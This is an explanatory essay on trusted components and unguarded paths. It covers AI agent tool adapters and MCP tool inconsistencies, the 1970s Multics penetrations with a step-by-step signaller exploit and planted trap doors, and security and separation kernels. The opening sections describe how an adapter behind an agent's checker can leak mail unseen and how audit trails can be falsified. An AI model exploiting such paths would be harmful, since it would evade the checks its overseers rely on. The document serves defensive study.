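# The trusted-component problem: unguarded paths, verified kernels and AI agent plugins

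## What a trusted component is and how it opens an unguarded path

In computer security, a trusted component is a part of a system whose failure can break the rules the system exists to enforce. It may be a driver (the code that operates a disk or a network card), a print spooler, a plugin, or the program that passes an AI agent's requests on to a mail server. Few people think of these parts as security equipment, but they carry out requests after an access check approves them. If a component does more than the check approved, the extra effect bypasses the check. This route around the check is an unguarded path. Engineers encountered this problem in the shared computers of the 1970s, and they are encountering it again in the tools that AI agents use.

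### Trusted and trustworthy

Ross Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Unlike in ordinary speech, calling a component trusted in this sense doesn't imply a good opinion of it. Anderson's example is an NSA employee seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted, because his betrayal does damage, but he is not trustworthy.

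Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traces a version of the same distinction through the 1970s and 1980s. In his version, trusted components are the ones that can hurt you, and trustworthy ones come with evidence that they will not. The reliance on evidence makes this version easier to apply, since people can ask for evidence but cannot check what a component will do in the future. He also shows how easily the two words are confused. Programmers came to call code with many privileges "trusted code", which a listener could easily take to mean that the code had earned those privileges.

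A security policy is a short statement of what the system must prevent or guarantee. In Ross Anderson's example, a bank's policy requires credits and debits to balance in every transaction, and two managers to authorise anything above a million dollars. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to be right for the policy to hold, including hardware and settings. The name is misleading. Gollmann writes that "TCBs do not guarantee trust, they ask for it", meaning that the policy depends on these components whether or not they are trustworthy.

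The kernel belongs to the TCB of nearly every policy. It is the part of the operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted control of the machine, so no lower layer can limit the damage from a mistake in it. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2020) puts the Linux kernel at around 20 million lines of source code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. A system that runs on Linux relies on all of that code, even if its owner never chose to.

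### What a check has to be like

The standard account of a good check comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

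Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the second of these properties complete mediation. They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They are also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

James Anderson concluded that if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. They therefore need the same scrutiny as the check itself, but in practice people tend to exempt programs without it.

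### One agent, one rule and a blind copy

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle routine correspondence. The agent is a language model and ordinary software that carries out the actions the model selects. The policy has one rule, which is that the agent's mail must stay inside the company. To send a message, the agent produces a structured call with recipient, subject and body fields. A checker reads the recipient field of every call and allows the call only if every address in that field belongs to the company.

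The mail adapter sits behind the checker. An adapter is code that translates an approved request into the form an outside system accepts. Drivers, connectors and tool wrappers do the same job. The mail adapter connects to the mail server and sends it a list of delivery addresses, and then the text.

One added line in the adapter could append an address at another firm as a blind copy. When the agent asks to write to Maria in accounts, the checker finds her address, confirms that it is internal and allows the call. The adapter then gives the server both addresses. Maria and the other firm both receive the message, but she sees nothing odd because a blind copy does not appear in the header.

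The checker has worked correctly, and "every call the checker allows obeys the rule" would remain true however long it ran. But "no mail leaves the company" is false from the first message. The two claims sound equivalent, but the first is about calls and the second is about mail, and only the adapter connects calls to mail.

The operating system's developers would reasonably leave this adapter out of their own TCB, because it is an ordinary program that cannot read other users' files or take over the machine. For the mail policy, however, it is as much a part of the TCB as the checker is. A TCB is always relative to a policy, so a manager who writes a new policy can bring an ordinary program into the TCB without anyone changing the code. Settings can become part of the TCB in the same way. If the mail server expands the internal address "all-staff" into a list of members, and an administrator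 adds a contractor's private address to that list, mail leaves the company even though the checker and the adapter both work as designed.

### Why the guarantee is a conjunction

In what follows, *to(c)* is the set of addresses in the recipient field of a call *c*, *sent(c)* is the set of addresses that receive mail when the adapter carries out *c*, and *In* is the set of the company's own addresses.

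- If the checker allows *c*, then *to(c)* ⊆ *In*. (The checker is right.)
- For every allowed *c*, *sent(c)* ⊆ *to(c)*. (The adapter does only what it declares.)
- So for every allowed *c*, *sent(c)* ⊆ *In*.

Without the second line, nothing follows about *sent(c)*, however good the evidence for the first. The second line must also hold for every adapter that can cause mail to go out, including a calendar adapter that mails invitations and a file-sharing adapter that mails links. The system's guarantee therefore holds only if the checker is right and every adapter does only what it declares.

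A further premise is that mail leaves only through a checked call. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls the general form of this premise "effect exclusivity". The paper's mathematical guarantee for agent software covers only effects that pass through the interface the authors modelled.

"Does only what it declares" can also be defined precisely. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. They treat each tool as a description that the model reads, paired with the code that runs. The two are inconsistent if the claimed function differs from the actual one, or if the code has effects that the description doesn't disclose, such as the blind copy.

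A tool can also do less than its description claims. This is often just a nuisance, but it is more serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool that was described as asking the user for approval before each order, but its code submitted the order directly. They also point out that MCP has no built-in way to verify a description, and that the model cannot inspect the code when it chooses a tool.

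A mathematical proof alone does not close the gap. A machine-checked proof is an argument that a program meets a precise statement of its behaviour, written in enough detail for another program to check every step. The code that does the checking can be fairly small. Heiser puts the core of Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof tool, at a few tens of thousands of lines. He considers it a major benefit that such proofs make assumptions explicit, since a proof that needs an unstated assumption fails.

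Anyone who tried to prove "no mail leaves the company" would have to write down an assumption about the adapter. But a proof that every allowed call has an internal recipient needs no such assumption, because the theorem is about calls, not mail. The error comes later, when somebody reports the theorem as "we have proved that the agent can't send mail outside".

### Twenty adapters

Suppose an agent has 20 adapters, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound. The probability that all 20 are sound is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 50 adapters, it is about 36%. To be 95% confident that all 20 are sound, one would need about 99.7% confidence in each.

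The 98% figure is invented but plausible. Shi and colleagues audited 17,030 MCP tools and found that 1,907 (11.2%) were inconsistent with their descriptions. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of those, or about 2.8% of all the tools. This estimate is rough, because a detector built on a language model made the judgments (with 96% precision on a hand-labelled sample) and some faults in other categories would also break a policy. With 97.2% in place of 98%, the chance that 20 tools are all free of undeclared side effects falls to about 57%.

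The assumption that faults are independent is the weak one. In the same data, 8.27% of the servers, the programs that supply the tools, accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools. The same type of fault tended to recur within a server, which Shi and colleagues plausibly attribute to shared habits, documentation styles and code templates. Adapters that share an author or a library will tend to be sound or unsound together.

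If each of 20 adapters has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is between 60%, if no two ever fail together, and 98%, if they always fail together. Clustered failures push that figure up. But when one adapter is bad, others from the same source deserve suspicion, and a second adapter from that source is a poor check on the first.

A bigger worry is that the calculation assumes a random draw, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for the bad adapter. An adapter with the extra line may also copy every message it sends, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 2% of messages leak.

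### Bug, malice and misuse

The line that adds the blind copy could have got there in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

It may be an honest bug, perhaps because a developer added the copy while testing and forgot to remove it. Bugs can also cause software to run the wrong tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, where two servers each offered a tool with the same name, such as "send_email". Cursor ran whichever tool came first in its list, regardless of which one the model picked, and a configuration file set the order. In the company's case, a checker could approve a message for the internal mail service and, without anyone intending harm, the software could then send it through an outside one.

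The adapter's author may instead have wanted the copies. Attackers have published agent tools of this sort, but the fear predates agents. James Anderson warned of "trap doors", hidden code that a malicious user could later activate to suspend the security controls. Heiser recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, which described a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) that plants a back door in the operating system it compiles. The compiler can also insert the code that does this into new copies of itself, so even people with the full source code would have great difficulty finding it.

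The last possibility is that the adapter is correct. Its developers may have written it for a help desk whose contract required a copy of every message to go to an outside archive. The manual says it does this, and the code follows the manual. Years later, somebody installs it behind the agent. Ross Anderson reports that many systems were advertised or even certified as secure because their hardware was, but broke badly when they ran a particular application or when people used the equipment in ways the designers had not foreseen. James Anderson had a similar complaint about the commercial systems of 1972. Their designers had assumed a benign environment and included controls to contain accidents, but the Air Force wanted to use the machines where some users might be hostile.

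Testing is a fair defence against bugs but a weak one against malice, since an author can write code that behaves correctly for only the first hundred messages. A proof that the adapter delivers to the listed recipients and nobody else would rule out both the bug and the malicious line. Whether a proof protects against misuse depends on the specification it starts from. The help-desk adapter would pass a proof against its own specification, which includes the archive copy. Catching that case takes a person who compares the conditions assumed when the adapter was written with the conditions it now runs in.

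### Why nobody notices

After the message to Maria, the checker's log records one allowed call with one internal recipient. The adapter returns "sent", which is true. An auditor who compares the log with the policy finds no violation, because the log records declared actions and the declared action complied with the policy. More logging at the same point would only produce more records of declared actions.

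In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal use does not reveal errors that open an unwanted path, because people do not normally try improper paths. They also observed that people quickly notice a mistake that wrongly refuses access, but may miss one that wrongly allows it. An adapter that lost one message in ten would soon draw complaints. One that adds a recipient draws none, so its developers don't get the feedback they would normally use to improve it. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that people could rely on detecting a break-in afterward, because it usually leaves no physical damage to the computer, and a clever intruder can undo the logical damage, including the internal records of tampering.

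One fix is for the company to enforce its rule in the outgoing mail server, which receives every delivery address, including blind copies. This works against this adapter, and it removes the adapter from the TCB without adding anything, because the mail server was already there. It fails if the adapter can connect directly to an outside mail service. There is no equivalent fix when the effect happens inside someone else's system, as with a payment or a change to a cloud account. The company may then have little evidence of what the adapter did beyond the adapter's own report.

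## 1972 to 1984: the Multics penetrations and the reference monitor

In the late 1960s, the builders of time-sharing systems, in which many people at terminals share one computer, hoped to make them safe by designing them carefully and then inspecting the result. *Security Controls in the ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) described a plan to put the security controls in an isolated part of the system, where people could check that they were correct and complete. *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, edited by Ware, was the report of a Pentagon task force formed in 1967 to recommend safeguards. James Anderson later worried that this report had done some harm, because a system could meet its criteria and still be insecure.

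Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT and its partners began in 1965, was the best case for the approach. Its designers had made security a goal from the start, and any user of the MIT machine could read the source code. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports that the vendor, Honeywell, declined an Air Force proposal for a project to improve the system's security because it thought Multics was already secure enough. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, Air Force officers who had both worked on Multics at MIT, set out to get evidence that Honeywell was wrong.

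### How Anderson arrived at the reference monitor

Their theory came from James Anderson's 1972 study, which Schell managed for the Air Force. The study began because the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers but didn't trust any operating system to keep them apart. The Air Force therefore ran separate machines or cleared every user to the highest level. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) cites the study panel's estimate that this might cost an extra $100 million a year.

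Until then, security staff had mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) considers a malicious user who already has an account and can write programs, and explains why the operating systems of the time could not stop such a person. A typical processor had two states. In the user state, the hardware kept a program inside its own block of memory. In the supervisor state, a program could reach memory outside its block, operate devices and change other programs' limits. Even a service that only needed to read its caller's data had to run in the supervisor state, because the operating system was in a different block. Operating systems therefore grew into single programs of 100,000 instructions or more, with full privileges throughout, and an error almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the machine.

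James Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635. The hardware confined users' programs properly, but those programs had to call GCOS to read or write a file, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check off. That left GCOS itself to do the checking, but it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too much for anyone to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

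Anderson found that in each successful attack he examined, the attacker's program, or the operating system working on the attacker's behalf, reached data or a program that the attacker had no right to. The remedy was a reference monitor, which would compare every reference with the rights of the user running the program, even when the operating system made the reference. Anderson credited the underlying ideas to Lampson, Graham and Denning, who had modelled access rights as a table of users and objects.

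James Anderson had less faith in testing a system by attacking it. Organisations hired "tiger teams" to try to break into their systems, and he noted that no known team had failed. Even a failure would have been weak evidence that a system was secure, because the team might have missed a flaw that a better team would find.

### The signaller

Multics stores programs and data in segments. For each process, it keeps a table of descriptors, which record where each segment is and whether the process may read, write or execute it. The processor checks a descriptor every time the process refers to a segment, so a user who can alter the descriptors can change what their process may access. Multics also ranks programs by privilege in eight rings. The supervisor, the most privileged part of the operating system, runs in ring 0, and ordinary programs run in ring 4.

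Karger and Schell attacked the version of Multics that ran on the Honeywell 645. This machine had no ring hardware, so software simulated the rings by switching between descriptor tables, which was slow. The processor also had a "master mode", in which it executed any instruction and skipped the access checks. The original design kept master-mode code in ring 0.

The signaller was an exception. When a program made an error such as dividing by zero, the signaller reported the fault to the program. To restart the process afterward, the signaller needed an instruction that worked only in master mode. Each fault meant a slow switch into ring 0 and back, so the designers let the signaller run in the user's ring, still in master mode. They saw no security problem, because the hardware let users enter master-mode code only at its first word, where a standard guard sequence checked the call. Somebody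 proposed a special audit of master-mode code in the user's ring, but according to Karger and Schell it never happened.

The guard sequence began by reading a number from a register, which told it which of the signaller's entry points the caller wanted. If the number was in range, it jumped to that entry point. If not, it saved the registers and jumped to a routine that crashed the system deliberately. It found the address of this routine through another register, the linkage pointer. In a legitimate call, the linkage pointer led to the signaller's own table of addresses. But the caller set this register, and the guard sequence used it without checking it. An attack went as follows:

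1. The attacker chooses a store instruction in the middle of a master-mode program and writes its address into his own memory. He sets the linkage pointer so that the guard sequence will find this address where it expects the address of the crash routine.
2. He loads the other registers with a forged descriptor and the location of the real descriptor he wants to replace.
3. He calls the signaller at its first word, with an entry number that is out of range.
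4. The guard sequence rejects the number and jumps to the attacker's chosen address. The processor is still in master mode, so it applies neither the access checks nor the rule about entering at the first word. The store instruction overwrites the real descriptor with the forged one.

The attacker could now give himself access to a segment that the system had denied him. He had to choose the store instruction carefully, because the instructions after it also ran and had to return control to him without damaging anything. On their first attempt, Karger and Schell used an out-of-date listing, ran the wrong instruction and caused a crash that the maintenance staff blamed on a disk error.

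Neither of the decisions behind this flaw looks dangerous alone. The unchecked jump was at least five years old; in memos reprinted in Clark's *Ancillary Reports* (1977), Multics developers traced it in the system's manuals to 1967 or earlier. It did little harm while the signaller stayed in ring 0, where only other supervisor code could call it. Moving the signaller would have been safe if the guard sequence could withstand a hostile caller, but its developers had designed it to catch stray calls within ring 0. Like the help-desk adapter behind the mail agent, the signaller worked in the setting its developers had in mind and was then moved to another. The people who moved it had no particular reason to check how an error path used the linkage pointer.

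Karger and Schell estimated that they spent half an hour identifying the flaw and two hours confirming it. They concluded that master-mode code in the user's ring violated the basic idea of Multics, because security then depended on a programmer thinking of every possible trick. But the developers wrote in their memos that one could still secure such code in principle, though the implementation was "very fussy". Honeywell's next processor, the 6180, removed the problem by ignoring the privileged mode outside ring 0.

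### The audit that nobody finished

The guard sequence's second fault was in how it saved the registers. It wrote them to the user's stack, a working area in memory, which it found through a register called the stack base. The early designers had locked this register so that only master-mode code could change it and supervisor code could rely on it to point to a safe place to write.

After MIT opened Multics to users, its developers realised that the lock made it very hard to implement programming languages that needed to switch quickly between stacks. They unlocked the register in 1971. They knew that code throughout ring 0 depended on the lock, so they began an audit to find it all. They never finished the audit, and they didn't repair most of the few problems they found until much later.

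Karger and Schell guessed that the audit had missed something, and it had missed a flaw in the guard sequence. A caller could point the stack registers at almost any location and make an invalid call, and the guard sequence would then write more than 20 words there with master-mode privileges. The caller controlled much of their contents.

They used this to plant a trap door in spare space belonging to the emergency shutdown program, a good hiding place because that program ran only when the system crashed. Afterward, a further call to the signaller let them execute any two instructions in master mode. The system loaded a fresh copy of ring 0 at least once a day, which erased the trap door, so they had to replant it before each session. They developed the attack on an Air Force Multics in Rome, New York, without crashing it. When they retyped it by hand for the MIT machine, their typing mistakes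 crashed that machine twice in one day.

The penetration team could now read and change protected memory, so they changed the user identity that Multics compared with its access lists. This let them act as the system administrator without logging in as one. Multics kept a separate copy of the user's name for messages to the operator. They left that copy unchanged, so the operator still saw the real user's name. They could also hide changes to files by restoring the old modification dates with a routine meant for use after backups. The audit trail then contained a plausible but false history.

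### Five hours on the improved machine

The Honeywell 6180 implemented rings in hardware, which blocked the software attacks that had worked on the 645. But the conversion introduced a flaw that was easier to exploit than any of the flaws those attacks had used.

On the 645, each ring had its own descriptor table, and the descriptors for the supervisor's segments were valid only in ring 0's table. The 6180 merged the tables into one. One of the supervisor's segments was a gate (a controlled entrance to ring 0) that let administrators shut down the system, read any segment and alter supervisor data. If an ordinary user asked for this gate by name, Multics checked the gate's access list and created a descriptor that refused access. But the system had already created another descriptor for the gate at start-up, without checking the list. Because the tables were merged, an attacker could use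 that descriptor from an ordinary program by calling the gate by its start-up number instead of its name.

After discovering this flaw, Karger and Schell built a working exploit in less than five person-hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it to Honeywell by sending an illegal message to the operator's console at the company's Phoenix plant. Honeywell then knew that a flaw existed and had seen its effect, but did not identify the cause until March 1974.

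Karger and Schell estimated that their whole evaluation on the 645 took 257 person-hours and $1,560 of computer time, and thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer could have done it. They had the system's source listings and a second machine to practise on, and their search was neither systematic nor complete. They had planned to find one flaw in each of three areas (hardware, software and operating procedures), so their results are weak evidence of how many flaws Multics had. But it is hard to argue that an intelligence service would have found such a small job too expensive.

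### The trap door that Honeywell shipped

An attacker who relies on a flaw loses access when somebody repairs it. Karger and Schell therefore tested whether they could put a trap door into the vendor's own software and have the vendor distribute it. On the 645, they altered the compiled copy of a supervisor routine and left its source code untouched. The routine behaved normally unless the caller supplied a secret 72-bit key, which let the caller copy any word in ring 0 to any other location in ring 0. Ordinary testing would almost certainly never find the key. Karger and Schell told Honeywell their results in the spring of 1973, and Honeywell recompiled the routine before the altered version could reach other customers.

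Karger and Schell went further on the 6180 by changing a routine in the development system at MIT. Their 1974 report mentions this in one vague sentence. They later explained that Honeywell had distributed the altered routine to customers, and that they had confirmed its arrival at the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon basement. They had made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it a working trap door. Nobody noticed the change until about a year after the report came out, when the routine returned an odd error during an intensive audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

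An audit eventually caught it, but the discovery depended on visible misbehaviour that a more careful attacker might have avoided. By then, the software had reached the kind of customer a spy would most want to target.

### A compiler that preserves its own trap door

A customer who distrusts the vendor's runnable code can compile the source instead, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code for this purpose. But the 1974 report had already described a compiler that could defeat this precaution by planting a trap door in the supervisor and preserving the alteration in new copies of itself. The PL/I compiler and most of the Multics supervisor were written in PL/I, a programming language, so a customer could recompile everything from clean source and still end up with the trap door. Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler, but they thought it practical at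 perhaps five times the cost of their other attacks.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a compiler that altered the Unix login program to accept a password known to the attacker. He described it in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better citation. Karger and Schell say the document was their report and that they sent him a new copy.

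David A. Wheeler gave a practical reply in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose a company has a compiler's source code and a runnable copy supposedly made by compiling that source with the same compiler. To check the copy, the company needs a second compiler from an unrelated developer.

1. It compiles the source with the second compiler. The result differs from the suspect copy byte by byte, because the two compilers generate different machine code, but it should behave as the source specifies.
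2. It uses this result to compile the same source again.
3. It compares the new result with the suspect copy.

If nobody has tampered with the suspect copy, both files come from programs that behave the same way and compile the same source, so they should match bit for bit. If the copy contains a self-preserving trap door, the new file will lack the trap door and the two files will differ. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler used the method to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and also applied it to GCC, a widely used C compiler.

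The method works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same source. The second compiler also becomes a trusted component, since a matching trap door in it would defeat the test. It can have bugs and even other trap doors, as long as they do not affect this compilation. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder than corrupting one. A match also does not show that the source is safe. The signaller would have passed the test because its flaw was in the source.

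### Four principles and the flaws behind them

In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder point out that security is a negative requirement, meaning that a designer has to show that no unauthorised route exists, which is much harder than showing that an authorised one works. They therefore recommend principles for designing the source so that such routes are less likely and easier to find. By early 1973, Jerome Saltzer was already compiling a list of every known way to defeat protection in Multics, and he asked of each bug, among other things, whether it violated a design principle. Clark's collection includes Saltzer's notes on the bugs that the developers had repaired.

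Economy of mechanism means keeping the design simple and small enough for people to inspect. Without it, an audit can go unfinished, as the stack-base audit did. A 1973 census in the same collection counted 1,201 entry points and about 157,000 words of code and constants in ring 0. The total was smaller than the developers had expected, but they still considered it impractical to audit ring 0 as it stood, partly because nobody had written down precisely what it was supposed to do.

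Multics violated complete mediation, the rule that every access must pass the check. When a user's program gave the supervisor a pointer, software on the 645 followed the pointer and checked that the user had access to the location it reached. But the hardware allowed pointers that advanced to another location with each use. The check followed the pointer to a location the user could access, and the supervisor then followed it to the next one, which had not been checked and could hold the supervisor's own data.

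The hardware had a gap too. Over a year, Karger and Schell ran a program for 1,100 operating hours that tested the 645's protection once a minute. They found no component failures, but while experimenting with the program they noticed that one unusual arrangement of instructions skipped the access check. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification engineers had made to the MIT machine and then copied to every other site.

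Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its job requires. The signaller had to execute a privileged instruction, so the designers ran it in a mode that allowed every instruction and turned off the access checks. With narrower rights, the bad jump might still have crashed the system, but it could not have rewritten a descriptor.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to allow it. The software that checked pointers violated this principle by accepting some complicated data types without checking them. Programs compiled with the first Multics PL/I compiler could pass these types to the supervisor. The developers had considered them too complex to check and had banned them from calls to the supervisor, but some later supervisor routines used them anyway. A user could therefore avoid the check by labelling data as one of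 these types. The developers could have changed the default to refusal, but this would have cut off people who still relied on the old compiler.

The designers had understandable reasons for these violations. They moved the signaller for speed, unlocked the stack base to accommodate programming languages, and left the permissive default in place for compatibility. Knowing the principles would have shown them how they were weakening security, but somebody would still have had to decide that security mattered more than speed, language support or compatibility.

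### Why repairs were not enough

The Multics developers drew a fairly hopeful lesson from their bug list. In Clark's collection, Saltzer and his colleagues observe that the security problems found so far were all errors of detail or implementation, and that none had required a change to the original overall design. The right kind of repair could also remove many errors at once. The 6180's hardware, for example, eliminated dozens by checking pointers automatically at the moment of use.

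Karger and Schell agreed that the design was sound and considered Multics significantly more secure than other commercial systems. But they had found new flaws in the 6180 after only a cursory look, and nobody could tell when the last flaw was gone. They thought that with some improvements, including classification labels on all data and a serious review of the code, Multics could serve users who all had at least a Secret clearance, because the Air Force could assume that no cleared user would attack the system.

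"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" (1974) concluded that restructuring Multics was essential if it was to be open to users without clearances. Multics already had hardware that could check every reference and rings that could protect the check from tampering, but ring 0 was far too large for anyone to certify as correct. The paper recommended moving the access controls into a security kernel, a privileged core small and simple enough to certify, and called certifiability the critical requirement.

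## 1976 to 1992: security kernels and the processes exempt from their rules

By the mid-1970s, the US Defense Department was paying for several attempts to build a security kernel. If developers put every function that security depended on into the kernel and proved the kernel correct, programmers could write the rest of the system however they liked, because no error or hidden malicious code outside the kernel could break the system's security policy.

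In *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980), Walker, like James Anderson, doubted that attacking a system could ever show it to be secure. He thought a kernel could eliminate unauthorised direct access, because it would check the label on every file and device against the rights of whoever asked for it.

### Two rules and three kernels

The policy came from military classification, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation turned into a mathematical model in 1973. Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, sets out the model's main rules. Subjects are running programs, objects include files and devices, and each has a security level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret.

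- **No read up:** a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*).
- **No write down:** a subject *s* may change an object *o* only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*).

The second rule is aimed at programs. A person with a Secret clearance may still write an unclassified letter. But suppose a user working at Secret opens a file in an editor whose author has added code to copy every file into an Unclassified one. The editor's reads are all legal, so only the second rule stops the copy. Someone who wants to write at a lower level has to work at that level for a while. Nibaldi's example is a user with a Top Secret clearance who operates as Unclassified to update the bowling scores.

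Ford Aerospace began building the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) for the Defense Department in 1978. The Unix-compatible system ran on the PDP-11/70 minicomputer and enforced these rules in its kernel. Honeywell worked on a version for SCOMP, its own minicomputer with extra protection hardware. On the PDP-11, Walker explains, devices had direct access to memory, so the kernel had to include the code for every device. SCOMP's hardware checked device transfers like any other use of memory, so the device code could stay outside the kernel.

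UCLA Secure Unix, a third project, divided the work differently. According to *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981), the UCLA kernel guaranteed only that no program could use an object unless the object's recorded protection data allowed it. A "policy manager" outside the kernel set that data. The kernel therefore didn't enforce the two rules itself, and its proof didn't cover whether the policy manager had applied them correctly.

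### The spooler that had to break the rules

John Rushby, then at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, argued that the kernel had never become the only software that mattered. His simplest example was the line-printer spooler, which keeps users' output in files until the printer is free, prints the files and then deletes them. A designer who tries to fit a spooler to the two rules has three options:

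1. Run the spooler at Top Secret and label every spool file Top Secret. The spooler can then read and delete them all. But an Unclassified user can't look at her own spool file, even to see how her job is progressing, because that would be reading up.
2. Keep the spooler at Top Secret but label each spool file at its owner's level. Users can now follow their jobs, and the spooler can read every file because it is reading down. But deleting a file changes it, so when the spooler tries to delete an Unclassified file, the kernel treats this as writing down and refuses. Used files pile up.
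3. Exempt the spooler from the rule against writing down.

Designers chose the exemption. A program with such an exemption is a trusted process.

The kernel refuses the deletion for a good reason. A malicious spooler that had just read a Top Secret document could signal its contents to an Unclassified user by deleting some of that user's files promptly and leaving others. But the exemption allows much more than deletion, since a spooler that can write to lower classification levels could copy the whole document into an Unclassified file. The designers of Multics had made a similar mistake when they gave the signaller access to every privileged instruction, although it needed only one.

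The spooler was one of many trusted processes. Those in KSOS also included parts of the network interface and programs that dumped and restored files. Nibaldi's list of jobs for trusted processes includes logging users in, changing a file's classification and making backups. She thought backup needed an especially high level of trust because the copies hold the protection labels as well as the data.

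A proof of security therefore had to cover the kernel and all its trusted processes, but Rushby's deeper objection was that nobody knew what to prove about the combination. Bell and LaPadula had included trusted processes in the final version of their model, but Rushby quotes Carl Landwehr, who had surveyed the field, as saying that they gave no technique for establishing when a process may be trusted.

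Nibaldi had outlined an answer two years earlier. For each trusted process, the developers would write an additional model of the ways it could violate the general rules, and prove that the program stayed within that model. She warned that the model and the proof would grow more complex as the process did more. Her approach is reasonable, but it supports Rushby's point, because the additional model can't be derived from the policy. A secure spooler, for example, must print the right classification on each header page and must not print part of one job inside another. Those requirements come from what a spooler does, and nobody could derive them from "no read up, no write down".

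### The Guard

The ACCAT Guard was a harder case for the kernel's supporters because its main job was to break the rules. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system went through freely. A Security Watch Officer had to read each message going the other way and decide whether to release it.

Walker had presented the Guard as an early application well suited to KSOS. Staff or programs would remove sensitive details from a reply, and the officer would then release it or send it back for more work. But KSOS allowed information to flow only upward, so the developers had to put the whole downward path, the only one that needed careful control, into trusted processes that were exempt from the kernel's main rule. Rushby couldn't see how the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security, and he quotes Landwehr's report that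 verifying the Guard's trusted processes had taken far more resources than planned.

He concluded that the fault lay in using one central mechanism to impose one policy on every part of a system. A system can enforce a policy at its outer edge even if some of its parts do not follow it internally.

### Separate machines inside one machine

Rushby's remedy starts with a system that has no kernel. Each user gets a private computer, and the only shared machine is a file server with a dedicated line to each computer. The users' computers can run any software, because they can reach each other only through the file server. Only the file server has to enforce the rules, and it runs a single program. A printer can be another machine with its own lines.

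After printing, something still has to delete the used files. But the printer box now requests a specific service from the file server, "delete this spool file", which the developers can specify and check. This is a much narrower permission than a general exemption from the rule against writing down. Rushby admitted that sceptics would call it a formidable task to work out what each box must guarantee. He replied that the same interactions existed in a system with a conventional kernel but were harder to see.

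Separate computers were expensive, so he proposed a separation kernel, which makes one processor behave like separate computers joined by fixed communication lines. The kernel gives each component, which he called a regime, its own region of the machine and lets regimes communicate only through the channels specified in the design. The kernel contains no security policy, and the components that enforce policy need no special privileges from it.

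One such kernel, the Secure User Environment (SUE), was already in use. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had built it for a PDP-11/34. SUE gave each regime a fixed part of memory and permanent control of its own devices. It did no scheduling, so a regime ran until it gave up the processor. The designers banned devices from writing directly to memory. The kernel took up about 5,000 words, including its data, roughly a thirtieth of the size of ring 0 in Multics, which did far more.

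Such restrictions were impractical for a general-purpose system. *A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) proposes connecting ordinary Unix machines, each dedicated to one security level, through small trustworthy devices that encrypt their traffic. Only machines at the same level share a key. Letting Secret machines also send files up to Top Secret ones is difficult, because a Secret machine can't send reliably unless the Top Secret machine confirms that the file arrived, and the confirmation is itself a message going down. Rushby and Randell therefore added a trusted file store between them, where the Secret machine leaves a file for the Top Secret machine to collect later.

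### The censor on the bypass

The case that best shows the value of a separation kernel is a network front end, a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a public network. It has four parts:

- The **red** side receives readable data from the computer.
- The **crypto** encrypts that data.
- The **black** side sends the encrypted data over the network.
- The **bypass** carries packet headers from red to black without encryption, because the two sides need to exchange them in order to cooperate.

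The policy is that no user data may reach the network in readable form. A faulty or malicious program on the red side could violate this policy by sending user data through the bypass, and the red software is too large to verify. The designers therefore put a small program called a censor on the bypass to check that everything passing through looks like a legitimate header.

The censor is the only software in this design that must be trusted to enforce the policy, apart from the separation kernel, which keeps the four parts separate. The crypto is also trusted, but it is a physical device. The red side can contain any number of bugs, as long as its only routes to the black side are through the crypto and the censor.

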